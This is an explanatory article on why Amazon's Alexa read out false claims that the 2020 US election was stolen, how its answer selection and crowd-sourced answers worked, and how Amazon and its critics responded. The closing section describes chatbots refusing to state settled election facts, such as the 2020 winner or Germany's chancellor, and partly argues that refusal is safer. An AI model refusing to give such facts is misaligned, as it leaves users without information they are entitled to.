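# Alexa's 2023 answers claiming the 2020 US election was stolen

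## What Alexa said and where its answers came from

Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, available on Echo smart speakers and on some headphones, televisions and cars. In 2023 it answered factual questions mainly by finding text written by others and reading it aloud. On 7 October 2023, Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post article *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* that some of what Alexa read out about the 2020 US presidential election was false.

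The report gives three such answers and the source Alexa named for each. Boing Boing transcribed a recording of one in *Amazon Alexa says the 2020 election was stolen* (2023). A woman asks, "Alexa, was the 2020 election stolen?" Alexa begins its reply with "From rumble.com" and continues, "the 2020 election was stolen by a massive amount of election fraud." Rumble is a video platform popular with American conservatives. In another answer, Alexa credited Substack, a newsletter service, and called the 2020 races "notorious for many incidents of irregularities" that pointed to fraud in large cities. Alexa also answered that Donald Trump had won Pennsylvania, and credited "an Alexa answers contributor", meaning an unnamed member of the public. Joe Biden won the election with 306 electoral votes, including Pennsylvania's, and multiple investigations found no evidence of fraud.

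Alexa answered correctly when questions were worded differently. It answered "Who won the 2020 election?" with "Democrat Joe Biden" and credited results from Reuters. When the Post asked whether the results were fraudulent, Alexa said there was no evidence of widespread fraud in Pennsylvania or anywhere else, and credited CNN. Alexa therefore gave opposite answers about fraud, apparently depending on how the question was phrased.

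The Washington Post also asked three rival products whether the election was stolen, and none of them endorsed the claim. Google Home answered that even William Barr, Trump's attorney general, said it was not stolen, and cited KCRA, a local NBC affiliate. Apple's Siri returned a list of links, including KCRA, the Associated Press and a journal of the National Academy of Sciences. ChatGPT rejected the claim outright and pointed to audits, recounts and court rulings. Google Home and Siri both pointed to KCRA, which suggests that a usable refutation was available to Alexa on the open web.

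The Post did not report how many trials it ran or list all its prompts, and it said it was unclear how long Alexa had been giving the false answers. Nor did it specify which version of Alexa it tested, as The Decoder pointed out in *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. The Decoder thought the answers most likely had nothing to do with the language-model upgrade Amazon had recently announced. The Post also disclosed a conflict of interest, since Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the newspaper, and its interim chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, sat on Amazon's board. The answers themselves are not in doubt, because Amazon acknowledged them and called them rare errors, but the test cannot show how many people heard them.

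### How Alexa chose a sentence

*Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant* (Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes how Alexa answers a question. The user says a wake word and then the question. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text and sends it to Amazon's servers, which return a text reply. A speech synthesizer then reads the reply aloud.

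Amazon's spokeswoman told the Post that Alexa drew on Amazon's own data, licensed content providers and "websites like Wikipedia". Amazon also collected answers from customers. A system can take a football score directly from a database, but the answers to many other questions appear only in ordinary prose, where the system has to find a suitable sentence.

Amazon's researchers have published a good deal on this task, which they call answer sentence selection. *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) divides the usual design into three phases. The system first retrieves documents or passages that look relevant, then ranks them and splits them into candidate sentences, and finally selects one sentence as the answer. Retrieval is often plain keyword search, according to Amazon Science's *On benchmark data set, question-answering system halves error rate*.

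*TANDA* (Garg, Vu and Moschitti, 2019) sets out the selection step formally. Given a question q and candidate sentences s₁ to sₙ, a neural network estimates a number p(q, sᵢ) for each candidate, and the system answers with the sentence that has the highest number. The paper calls p the "probability of correctness", which could mislead, because the network computes p from the words of the question and the candidate, without looking for evidence that the candidate is true.

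Truth does play a part earlier, when the researchers train the network on questions paired with sentences. Each pair has a label, supplied by people or taken from an existing dataset, that marks whether the sentence correctly answers the question. For the first stage of training, Garg and colleagues used some 57,000 questions with sentences from Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as right if it lay in the passage that answered the question and contained the short answer that annotators had marked. The wrong examples were other sentences from the same page, most of them true but irrelevant to the question. A network trained on such pairs learns to tell an answer from a non-answer, but it gets little training in telling a true answer from a false one that has the same form.

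The second stage used web sentences labeled by human annotators, and the researchers estimated that 20 to 25 percent of the labels were wrong. They then tested the system on questions from Alexa users, leaving out those for which no candidate sentence was correct. The best version put a correct sentence first for about 75 percent of questions in one sample and 58 percent in another. Zhang and colleagues later ran the same kind of model on a much larger web collection, where its top choice was right about 49 percent of the time. Their own design raised that to 55 percent.

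Traditional models also scored each pair of question and candidate answer while "ignoring any information from the document" that contained the answer, according to Han, Soldaini and Moschitti (2021) in *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget*. This was for speed, since a voice assistant has to reply almost at once. In such a design, engineers can account for a source's reliability only before the scoring, when they decide which sites the system may search, or afterwards, with a filter. Zhang and colleagues took the pages for their research collection from the 5,000 most popular web domains. Choosing popular domains is a reasonable way to get broad coverage, but popularity is a poor guide to accuracy on a disputed election.

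Researchers generally treated checking a claim as a separate problem. *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (2019) notes that earlier contests for systems that rank answers on community forums counted an answer as good if it tried to address the question, "irrespective of its veracity". In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a dataset for systems that must find evidence for or against a claim. Part of that work took place at Amazon's research office in Cambridge, England. Their best system reached an accuracy of just under 32 percent, so automatic verification was hardly ready for a consumer product at the time.

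None of these papers establishes what software was running in Alexa in October 2023, and Amazon declined to tell the Post why Alexa drew its election answers from unvetted sources. What follows is therefore an illustration of the general mechanism and not a reconstruction of the fault. Suppose the system holds two candidates, based on answers the Post heard:

- Sentence A: "The 2020 election was stolen by a massive amount of election fraud."
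- Sentence B: "There is no evidence of widespread fraud in the 2020 election."

Suppose also that the system scores each sentence by counting how many of the question's main words it contains. "Was the 2020 election stolen?" has three main words: "2020", "election" and "stolen". Sentence A contains all three and sentence B only two, so the system reads out the false sentence. A more neutral question, "Is there evidence of fraud in the 2020 election?", has four main words. Sentence B contains all four and sentence A three, so the system reads out the true sentence. Neither score depends on whether the sentence is true. Deleting the word "no" from sentence B would make it false without changing its score.

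A trained network is much subtler than this count and can detect the difference that "no" makes. But both versions of sentence B answer the question directly and fluently, and choosing between them takes knowledge of the world beyond the two sentences.

There is evidence that Alexa's answers varied with the wording of a question. In autumn 2019 the technology news site VentureBeat found that Alexa answered "Why are cows bad for the environment?" but apologized for not knowing when asked "Are cows bad for the environment?" That same season, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos tested this more systematically by asking an Echo speaker 1,112 questions about trending topics over two weeks, using four standard phrasings. When Alexa had understood the topic, it gave a relevant reply to 80 percent of "Can you tell me about" questions and 62 percent of "What is new with" questions. The sources of its answers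 also changed with the phrasing.

The same audit found that 99.4 percent of Alexa's relevant replies were accurate, which is the best evidence in its favor and fits Amazon's description of the election answers as rare. But the auditors deliberately used general phrasings and never asked Alexa to confirm or deny a contested claim, the kind of question it answered wrongly in 2023. Phrasing cannot be the whole explanation, because Google Home handled the question of a stolen election without trouble. The choice of sources, or some check on the answer, must also have made a difference.

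### Answers from the public

The Pennsylvania answer came instead from Alexa Answers, an Amazon program that used customers' replies to fill gaps in Alexa's knowledge. The program began by invitation in 2018. Amazon reported in its announcement, *Alexa gets even smarter thanks to you*, that an internal trial had already added more than 100,000 responses in a month. In September 2019 Amazon opened the program to anyone with an account.

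When enough people asked a question that Alexa could not answer, the question appeared on a website where contributors could type a reply. According to The Columbian's *Alexa Answers raises questions about information quality, transparency issues*, replies could be up to 300 characters long, and contributors received points and badges but no money and could not add citations. Alexa then read the reply to the next person who asked and credited it to an Amazon customer.

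Amazon moderated the scheme with automatic filters, human editors and feedback from users. After reading out a contributed answer, Alexa asked, "Did that answer your question?" As VentureBeat explains, the responses raised or lowered the answer's score, which was considered alongside star ratings from other contributors. Amazon withheld answers that fell below a threshold and served higher-scoring ones more often. If a question had several answers, Alexa might rotate among them until one outscored the others. Contributors could also flag a bad answer to have it removed, but some listeners might already have heard it.

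This arrangement measures whether listeners are satisfied. That may be good enough for a question about wine with chili, but someone who already believes that Trump won Pennsylvania could well say that an answer repeating the claim was helpful. Even on neutral subjects, the filters let errors through. VentureBeat found contributors' answers stating that the hottest flame is orange and that the human body has 420 pressure points. Fortune (2019) warned that the scheme could end with a smart speaker "blithely spouting fake news" and conspiracy theories.

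An Amazon spokesperson said in 2019 that politics was off-limits to Alexa Answers, and Alexa executive Bill Barton said the company did not want "a shrill forum" for political argument, according to Android Central's *Alexa Answers allows strangers on the internet to answer your Alexa questions*. An answer about who won Pennsylvania falls under that ban. It is unclear from the Post's report whether Amazon had relaxed the rule by 2023 or its filters missed the answer.

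### Why a spoken answer may carry more weight

Alexa's users hear one answer and have, as Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos put it, little ability to "navigate or compare other results", while someone who finds a false page through a search engine can see other headlines, recognize a publisher or check a date. They cite a 2019 survey of more than 800 smart-speaker owners, in which 74 percent used voice assistants for general questions and 42 percent said they often sought news.

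The Post cited research from King's College London on why listeners might believe what they hear. *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications* (Bispham, Sattar and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Users seem to have "higher trust" in voice assistants because of their humanlike characteristics. They may also attribute the words to Amazon or Google because they don't notice that an outside party supplied them. The paper concerns add-on applications by outside developers, not Alexa's built-in answers. The researchers had a chatbot converse with 1,612 of these applications and found 17 cases of misinformation, but they did not measure users' trust. They took the points about trust from earlier studies.

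More direct evidence comes from *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), which examined how people rated exchanges with Alexa. It reports "overwhelming trust" in Alexa's responses and describes a participant who did not seem bothered by a factual error. But only seven exchanges broke the study's standard for truthful conversation, which is little evidence for a general conclusion.

Alexa credited its sources inconsistently, though the Post observed that most generative AI systems of the time named none at all. In the 2019 audit, 60 percent of the replies to questions that Alexa had understood came with no identifiable source. A credit ought to help listeners judge an answer, since anyone who knows Rumble can discount one that begins "From rumble.com". But Alexa's credits lasted a second or two and were read in the same voice as everything else.

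Amazon had also encouraged people to ask Alexa about elections. Before the 2018 midterms, it published *Alexa, what's my election update* on its company site. *Alexa, what's my election update* called voice a "simple, and delightful way to learn about election information". Amazon promised ballot information from the nonpartisan encyclopedia Ballotpedia, live results from the Associated Press, and a "war room" of writers, engineers and data scientists to keep the answers accurate. For the 2020 campaign, GearBrain reported, Amazon added the political news site RealClearPolitics and the transcript service Factca.se to its sources. A week before the vote, the California Secretary of State (2020) announced an Alexa application, developed with Amazon's cloud division, that told voters where their polling place was and when it closed.

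VentureBeat's *Voice assistants are doing a poor job of conveying information about voting* described inconsistent answers to voting questions from the leading assistants in 2020. Most of Amazon's arrangements dealt with practical matters: dates, ballots, candidates and results. Alexa's correct answer about who won, which credited Reuters, fits that pattern. Whether the election had been stolen was a different kind of question, and people were still asking it in 2023, when Alexa took its answer from Rumble.

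## How Amazon, its critics and opponents of blocking saw the episode

Amazon's public defense of Alexa consists of a few sentences from a spokeswoman, Lauren Raemhild. She told The Washington Post that the answers were "errors that were delivered a small number of times" and that Amazon fixed them quickly once it knew of them. She also said the company continually audits and improves its systems for detecting and blocking inaccurate content. Amazon gave the news site Insider the same statement, according to Tech Newsday's *Alexa spreads election fraud misinformation* (2023).

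Amazon had a reasonable case. Alexa had an estimated 70 million or more users and drew on many sources, so some bad answers were bound to get through, and it is fair to judge a company partly by how it responds. Alexa's replies changed after the Post asked for comment. Raemhild also said that during elections Alexa works with "credible sources" such as Reuters, Ballotpedia and RealClearPolitics, and names the outlet so that customers know the source. On this view, a listener who hears "From rumble.com" has enough information to judge the claim.

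Both assurances apply "during elections", but the Post reported the false answers almost three years after the 2020 vote and more than a year before the next presidential election. Raemhild may have been describing arrangements that covered live results but not old disputes. Spoken credits are not always reliable either. A year later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2024) reported that Alexa was attributing to it false claims of the kind it had fact-checked.

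The phrase "a small number of times" is hard to assess because Amazon published no count, and even a count would mean little without the number of people who asked. If 200 people asked Alexa whether the election was stolen and it told all 200 that it was, those answers would be a tiny share of all the answers Alexa gives, but the failure rate on that question would be 100 percent.

### The case for holding Amazon responsible

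Jacob Glick, then a policy counsel at Georgetown University's law school, told the Post that Alexa's answers were "alarming". He had been investigative counsel to the House committee on the attack of 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. He said that large companies that lend support to the "big lie", a common name for the claim that Trump really won, help to preserve "the animating narrative of American domestic extremism". He also expected the problem to spread, because AI models that draw on an internet full of platforms indifferent to democracy will pick up dangerous material.

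Glick's warning about extremism assumes that hearing a false answer leads people to believe it or act on it, and nobody has measured whether it does. The case for Amazon's responsibility doesn't need that assumption. Amazon decided which sources Alexa could use, and it promoted Alexa as a place to get election news. It had also worked with the Census Bureau to keep Alexa from spreading falsehoods that might deter people from taking part in the census, so it had already treated accuracy on at least one civic subject as part of its job and found ways to work on it.

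On 19 October 2023 two Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Representative Joseph Morelle of New York, wrote to Jeff Bezos, by then Amazon's former chief executive. Klobuchar chaired the Senate Rules Committee, and Morelle was the senior Democrat on the House Administration Committee. Some states would send out ballots for 2024 as early as that December, they wrote in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Klobuchar, Morelle press Bezos on plans to prevent election misinformation on Alexa* (2023), so Amazon needed to act promptly. The conservative news site Must Read Alaska printed the text in *D.C. Democrats want Amazon to stop Alexa from using Rumble, Substack*. The letter asked for answers by 3 November to four sets of questions:

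- What is Amazon's policy on election misinformation and disinformation spread by Alexa, and what has the company done to make Alexa's information more accurate?
- How does Amazon vet responses from contributors, particularly on elections?
- What further protections will Amazon introduce before the 2024 elections?
- How can users and others complain about misinformation from Alexa?

The second question concerns Alexa Answers, the scheme behind the Pennsylvania reply. Other answers came from the websites Rumble and Substack, but the lawmakers did not ask directly how Alexa chooses websites. They also did not ask how many people had heard the false answers or how long Alexa had been giving them. Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, put similar questions to Amazon in September 2024 about a different fault, according to Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's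 Trump censorship*.

No reply from Amazon to Klobuchar and Morelle appears to be public. That is weak evidence that Amazon ignored them, since companies' replies to Congress often become public only when a lawmaker releases them. Senator Christopher Coons's website, for instance, hosts Amazon's (2019) letter answering his questions about Alexa and privacy. In August 2024, Senator Mark Warner published Amazon's response to his inquiry about the Munich election accord (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies*, 2024).

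### Two possible causes

Meredith Broussard, an associate professor at New York University who has written a book on bias in technology, gave the Post two explanations, neither of which Amazon has confirmed.

Her first explanation was that the fault came from an attempt to be fair. She said developers worried about charges of bias often alternate between sources from the left and the right, but the most popular sources on each side "vary dramatically in quality". The Post gave an example of how such efforts can go wrong. The Messenger, a news company, had just announced a partnership with an AI firm called Seekr to "eliminate bias" in its journalism. Seekr's website rated some articles from One America News, a pro-Trump network, "very high" for reliability and several from the Associated Press "very low".

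An attempt at political balance would explain why Alexa cited CNN in one answer and Rumble in another, but so would a system that matches sentences to the wording of a question. Asking exactly the same question many times could help separate the two explanations. The answers should vary if Alexa was alternating between left and right, but stay mostly the same if it was responding only to wording. The Post reported different answers to different wordings, which fits the second explanation a little better, but it did not report repeated trials of the same question. Balance between news outlets also would not explain the Pennsylvania answer, which came from a member of the public.

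Broussard also suggested that Amazon, which was preparing a new Alexa, may have stopped investing in the old one. She said abandoned technology tends to get "exploited by bad actors". Neglect fits the Pennsylvania answer well, because a rule such as Amazon's 2019 ban on politics in Alexa Answers needs people to enforce it. Her point about bad actors is more speculative. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone planted the election answers deliberately, and a contributor who sincerely believed that Trump won Pennsylvania could have caused the same result.

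The two explanations are compatible, since a company could adopt a poor rule for choosing sources and then neglect it, but they call for different remedies. If the rule was at fault, Amazon needed to judge sources by their record of accuracy instead of their politics. If the cause was neglect, it needed to put more staff and money into an aging product, or replace it. The Decoder's simpler view, that Alexa seemed to have access to the wrong sources, fits both explanations.

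### The objection to blocking

Matt Taibbi, a journalist who publishes on Substack, attacked the Klobuchar and Morelle letter on 26 October in the Racket News article *Amy Klobuchar, You Suck*. He credited Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship, with alerting him to the letter. The article is mostly invective, but it contains a serious argument about who gets to decide which news sources count as "verified".

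Taibbi's example was the Post itself, which had repeatedly relied on Hamilton 68, a project that claimed to track Russian influence on Twitter. Taibbi used internal Twitter documents to report that the accounts it followed belonged mostly to ordinary people in the United States and other Western countries, and the Post then corrected eight articles. He said the paper would not have had to admit the error without Substack. If his account is right, an assistant that trusted the Post and excluded Substack would have repeated the mistake and missed the correction. He also objected to the narrowing of public debate, saying that established media already had "99% of the informational space" and that a senator was now asking one of the world's biggest distributors to shut out thousands of independent writers.

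The Hamilton 68 example shows that a publisher's reputation is an imperfect guide. It supports judging articles one by one, which is harder than approving or banning whole platforms. It doesn't justify Alexa reading out a sentence that nobody has checked, and Taibbi did not argue that the stolen-election claim was true. He overstated the letter when he described it as a demand that Alexa stop citing Substack and Rumble. In the text that Must Read Alaska printed, the lawmakers name neither company and do not ask for a ban. They do complain that some answers came from contributors "instead of verified news sources", so Taibbi had grounds for inferring which sources they preferred.

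Taibbi conceded that the letter "isn't illegal", because Klobuchar did not phrase it as an order or imply a threat of regulation. Five months before the Alexa report, a federal appeals court had ruled on a very similar dispute in *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023). In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon about a book that disputed the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. She asked the company to report within 14 days on how far its algorithms promoted such material, and to plan changes. The book's authors and publisher sued her. The court held that officials may try to persuade a company to stop distributing someone's speech but may not coerce it. The judges considered the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. They found that Warren had stayed within the law.

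By that test the Alexa letter looks safer than Warren's. Warren had accused Amazon of "potentially unlawful" conduct and asked it to change its algorithms, while Klobuchar and Morelle mainly asked questions and mentioned no penalty. Neither could punish Amazon alone. Judge Mark Bennett, who agreed with the result in Warren's case but not with all the reasoning, gave opponents of such letters their best legal point. He noted that a single senator could still press for hearings and subpoenas or introduce hostile legislation, and that a reasonable reader might take some parts of Warren's letter as a threat. The technology trade group NetChoice called her letter probably lawful "if ill-advised", and a critic of the Alexa letter could take the same position. But Alexa had begun refusing some election questions after a newspaper's inquiry, before the letter was written, which weakens any claim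 that lawmakers forced Amazon to act.

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile been complaining that Amazon restricted too much content. In December 2022 Jordan wrote to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that "Big Tech is out to get conservatives" and was suppressing speech on the Biden administration's instructions. The letter, which the House Judiciary Committee (2022) published, renewed complaints about books and documentaries that Amazon had refused or removed, and about its cloud division's decision to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Jordan became the committee's chairman in January 2023. The next month he subpoenaed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft for their communications with the executive branch about restricting content, with a deadline of 23 March. According to CBS News' *House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenas big tech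 CEOs*, he wanted to learn whether officials had "coerced and colluded with companies" and to consider new limits on such contacts.

Jordan's subpoena came eight months before the Post's report and was not a response to Alexa's answers. It helps explain why a company in Amazon's position might hesitate to exclude a platform that conservatives favored, although there is no evidence that it affected Alexa. Unlike the Klobuchar and Morelle letter, the subpoena had legal force, but it demanded documents and did not tell Amazon what Alexa should say.

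Whether someone may publish the claim that the election was stolen is a separate question from whether a voice assistant should state it as fact. Blocking an answer on Alexa doesn't remove the claim from Rumble or Substack. Amazon is also free to choose what it distributes. The law professor Eric Goldman made this point about the vaccine book in *Another Jawboning Case Fails in the Ninth Circuit*, where he wrote that Amazon had "the prerogative and perhaps moral obligation" to turn such business away. Taibbi's worry about independent publishers still applies, because an assistant that gives one answer leaves out everyone else, and a blanket ban on a platform would also exclude its accurate writers. But Alexa could have avoided stating anything false, without suppressing anyone's opinion, by attributing the fraud claim to the people who made it and adding that investigations found no evidence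 for it.

### Where the positions part

Amazon treated the answers as isolated errors, while its critics suspected a design flaw. The critics' strongest evidence is that Alexa took false or misleading statements about the election from three separate sources. This suggests a general weakness in how Amazon selected or checked answers on the subject, rather than a single bad web page. It does not show how often users heard such answers, and Amazon could be right that few did.

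They also disagree about whether blocking an answer fixes the problem. When the Post repeated the questions it had flagged, Alexa replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not able to answer that." Refusing to answer is better than giving a false answer, and it is easy to defend as an emergency measure. But it falls well short of Glick's demand that companies do everything they could to stop the "big lie", because a person who asks whether the election was stolen still doesn't learn that it wasn't. The CNN answer that Alexa gave to a differently worded question would have been a suitable reply.

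Amazon responded with a brief statement and changed some of Alexa's answers. Klobuchar and Morelle wanted a stated policy and a way to complain. Neither they nor Glick, in the remarks the Post quoted, asked Amazon to correct the false answers for people who had already heard them. Taibbi wanted listeners to have access to a wider range of writers. Both camps would have gained from knowing how Amazon chose Alexa's sources. Critics could have checked whether unreliable sites were still in use, and independent publishers could have seen whether Amazon had excluded them and why. Republicans later demanded explanations too. In September 2024, Jordan and Senator Lindsey Graham both wrote to Amazon about Alexa's answers on Trump and Kamala Harris. Graham called the answers "election interference" in a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

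## Whether Amazon fixed the problem

Amazon changed the specific answers that outsiders complained about, often within hours, but it did not fix the underlying weakness. In June, September and October 2024, journalists, users and fact-checkers found Alexa giving new answers that were wrong, irrelevant or one-sided, many of them about politics.

In October 2023, Alexa began refusing to answer the questions that The Washington Post had flagged to Amazon, but the Post found that other questions still led it to say there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Amazon seems to have blocked answers to particular questions without, at first, fixing whatever had let the false claims through. Its statement that the errors were "quickly fixed" was true of the flagged questions but not of the subject as a whole. A later test gives some reason to think Amazon did more in the weeks that followed.

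### The retest in June 2024

The Washington Post returned to the subject eight months later in *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* (2024). Alexa sometimes answered correctly that Biden had won, but several times it replied, citing RealClearPolitics, that Trump was "the front-runner for the Republican Nomination at 89.3%". Small changes to the question, such as asking whether Trump won in 2020, produced other odd answers. Alexa once said, citing Reuters, that Trump had beaten Ron DeSantis in Iowa in 2024. Another time it said it did not know who "will win" the 2020 election, then gave polling data.

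The answers that the Post quoted in June were an improvement, since none claimed fraud or named Trump as the winner of 2020, although the Post did not report asking again whether the election was stolen. The sources had improved too, since Amazon had named both Reuters and RealClearPolitics as credible partners in 2023. But Alexa used accurate or at least respectable material from them to answer the wrong question, which excluding Rumble would not have prevented. The remark about who "will win" in 2020 reads like a reply written before the election that nobody removed afterward.

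Amazon spokeswoman Kristy Schmidt told the Post that the company continually tests Alexa and studies customer feedback. When a response falls short, she said, "we quickly block the content". But ChatGPT and Siri answered the Post's questions about the US election accurately, so the technology of the time could give the right answer.

Meanwhile, David Limp, the head of the division that built Alexa, had left, and the division had laid off staff. That fits Meredith Broussard's suggestion that Amazon had neglected the old assistant, though it doesn't show that the layoffs caused any particular error.

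### Harris, Trump and the missing override

On 3 September 2024 an account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa said it could not promote a party or candidate. When the woman asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave reasons to support her. The fact-checking service VERIFY confirmed that Alexa had treated the two candidates differently. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* reported similar results from its own tests.

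The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) drew its explanation from internal documents the newspaper had obtained. In late 2023, Amazon had added a component called Info LLM to make Alexa more accurate. "LLM" apparently stands for large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which composes text instead of finding it. Amazon added the component around the time of the stolen-election report, but the Post did not say that one led to the other.

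According to the documents, Alexa at first made fewer errors on political questions after the change. This is the best evidence that Amazon made progress, although no figures from the documents are public. Alexa could also give more wrong answers despite a lower error rate, because people ask many more political questions as an election approaches. If Amazon halved the error rate while the number of questions tripled, Alexa would give 50% more wrong answers than before.

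Info LLM accounts for the praise of Harris, but the refusal about Trump came from a manual override, a fixed reply that Amazon's staff write for a certain kind of question to replace Alexa's usual answer. Amazon representatives explained this to House Judiciary Committee staff, according to a source familiar with the briefing cited in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. That unnamed source is the only public source for the numbers.

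The source said Amazon had written overrides for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because very few people were asking Alexa for reasons to vote for her. Between 21 July, when Biden withdrew and Harris entered the race, and 2 September, users asked 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris.

The Trump override alone covered more than 98 percent of the requests about the two nominees, so someone who ranked political questions by volume would have had little reason to notice Harris. The remaining questions passed through to the ordinary system, where the language model composed a reply. The override made Alexa appear to have taken a side, when without it Alexa might have offered reasons to vote for either candidate.

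The same difficulty applies to the stolen-election answers. People can ask about 2020 in many ways, most of them rare, and if staff write replies only for the common wordings, the system that made the mistake will still answer the rest. How often people ask a question is also a poor guide to the damage a reply can do. Alexa received at most 225 requests for reasons to back Harris in those six weeks, but the video of one such reply drew millions of views.

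Fox Business' source said Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video's appearance and had an override for Harris in place within two hours. Finding the cause took longer, according to the Post, so the override was in place before the engineers knew what had gone wrong. An employee also blocked Alexa's reply to "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?", which had listed several reasons. While troubleshooting, another employee found that Alexa still named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate after he had left the race, an error that Info LLM had not caused.

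When VERIFY tested several Echo devices on 6 September, Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for either candidate. Testing more than one device was sensible because Fox Business had found that some responses varied by speaker model.

### The letters and the audit

Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on 4 September. Graham (2024) said the answers suggested that Amazon's technology was "interfering in the election", put Jassy "on notice" and demanded a prompt account of what had happened and how Amazon would respond. Fox Business reported that Representative Jim Jordan then sent a letter asking for a briefing by 26 September and saying that his committee's 2023 subpoena already covered the matter.

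Unlike Klobuchar and Morelle the year before, Jordan asked how long the error had lasted and how often the question had come up. He also asked how Amazon had generated the Harris answer and whether the company had corresponded with the executive branch about it. Nobody obtained figures like those from the briefing for the stolen-election answers. Jordan also asked how the correction would affect people's ability to hear reasons to vote for Trump. Amazon made the treatment equal by having Alexa refuse both questions, so people still could not get those reasons from it.

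Amazon apologized at the briefing, according to Fox Business' source. The company then audited its system and extended the overrides, which had covered only presidential candidates, to all candidates and some other election-related prompts. This would have prevented the Harris incident, but staff still had to foresee what people would ask.

Steven Cheung, a spokesman for Trump's campaign, asked the Post whether Amazon would have caught the error "if nobody pointed it out on social media", and answered that it would not. Some evidence supports him, since a user's video exposed that error and a newspaper found the 2023 answers. But errors that Amazon catches itself rarely become news, so the public record overrepresents errors found by outsiders. Amazon found the error about Kennedy internally, for example, and the public learned of it only through leaked documents.

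### False claims credited to fact-checkers

In October 2024 a reader told the charity Full Fact that Alexa, when asked about the Northern Lights, had said that a research facility in Alaska had generated them. Alexa attributed the claim to Full Fact, whose article on the subject says the opposite. When Full Fact ran its own tests, Alexa also cited the charity for false claims that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, would boycott diplomatic relations with Israel and that members of Parliament could claim £50 for a breakfast. Alexa answered some questions correctly, for example citing Full Fact to say that Nurofen tablets do not contain graphene oxide.

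Nearly all of Full Fact's articles open with two boxes, one stating the claim being checked and the other giving the verdict. The charity concluded that Alexa had probably read out the claim and ignored the verdict. Full Fact also tags both parts with ClaimReview, a web standard that helps software such as search engines tell them apart. A system that scores a sentence without considering the rest of the page, as the older answer-selection models did, is prone to this mistake.

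Amazon said it was working on the problem, and by the next day the charity Full Fact could no longer reproduce the errors. Full Fact then asked Alexa different questions. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) lists five more false answers, four of which Alexa credited to the Australian Associated Press and one to the Philippine organization VERA Files. Alexa said in one answer that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists, and in another that the former dictator Ferdinand Marcos owned gold bars at the Bank of England.

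This time an Amazon spokesperson explained the responses, saying they "were pulled out of context from their sources", including fact-checking sites that quote false claims to debunk them. The company also said, much as it had in 2023, that Alexa had given the answers "a very small number of times" and that Amazon had fixed them once it knew of them. The five answers had stopped by the following day. But several days later Alexa was still saying that the infectious-disease expert Anthony Fauci had married Ghislaine Maxwell's sister, and credited an entertainment site that calls the claim incorrect. Full Fact did not say whether it had reported that answer to Amazon.

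These errors did not concern the 2020 election, but they are relevant to Alexa's wrong answers about it. Critics had objected that Alexa relied on Rumble, Substack and an anonymous contributor. In Full Fact's tests, Alexa took falsehoods from fact-checking organizations, so vetting sources could solve only part of the problem. Alexa also needed to recognize whether a page was making a claim or rejecting it. Spoken credits, which Amazon had offered in 2023 as a protection for listeners, made these errors more persuasive because they attributed the false claims to fact-checkers.

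### Refusing or answering

Like Amazon, Google and Microsoft preferred silence on elections by 2024. When asked in June who won in 2020, Google's Gemini said it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search, while Microsoft's Copilot sent users to Bing. Both companies told the Post that they had designed their chatbots to refuse questions about US elections because they thought it safer to direct people to their search engines. Microsoft cited "an abundance of caution" in a statement printed by the NZ Herald. Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*.

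They had reason to be cautious. Studies had found chatbots spreading misinformation about European elections, and under a new European law, companies that failed to guard against such harms could be fined up to 6 percent of global revenue. The risk remains. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An error about polling hours may cause a voter to miss the election, so it is safer for a chatbot to refuse to answer and let the voter look them up.

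Jacob Glick, who had criticized Alexa's answers in 2023, told the Post in June 2024 that companies should give "unhesitatingly and maybe unflinchingly clear information about undisputed facts". He added that their decisions "aren't neutral". Trump still disputes the 2020 result, so "undisputed" is not quite accurate, but the result is settled, and courts repeatedly rejected challenges to it. Refusing to answer can make the question seem open.

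The argument for caution is strongest when facts are still changing, as with a live count or a polling place that has moved. It is much weaker for an election that ended years ago, because a company can check the winner once. A blanket policy ignores this difference. The German magazine Der Spiegel found that Gemini would not even identify Germany's chancellor. Instead of refusing to answer or relying on whatever the software produced, Amazon's staff could have used a manual override to state that Biden won and that investigations found no evidence of fraud. The override would still have missed unusual wordings, but people who asked the common questions would have received an answer.

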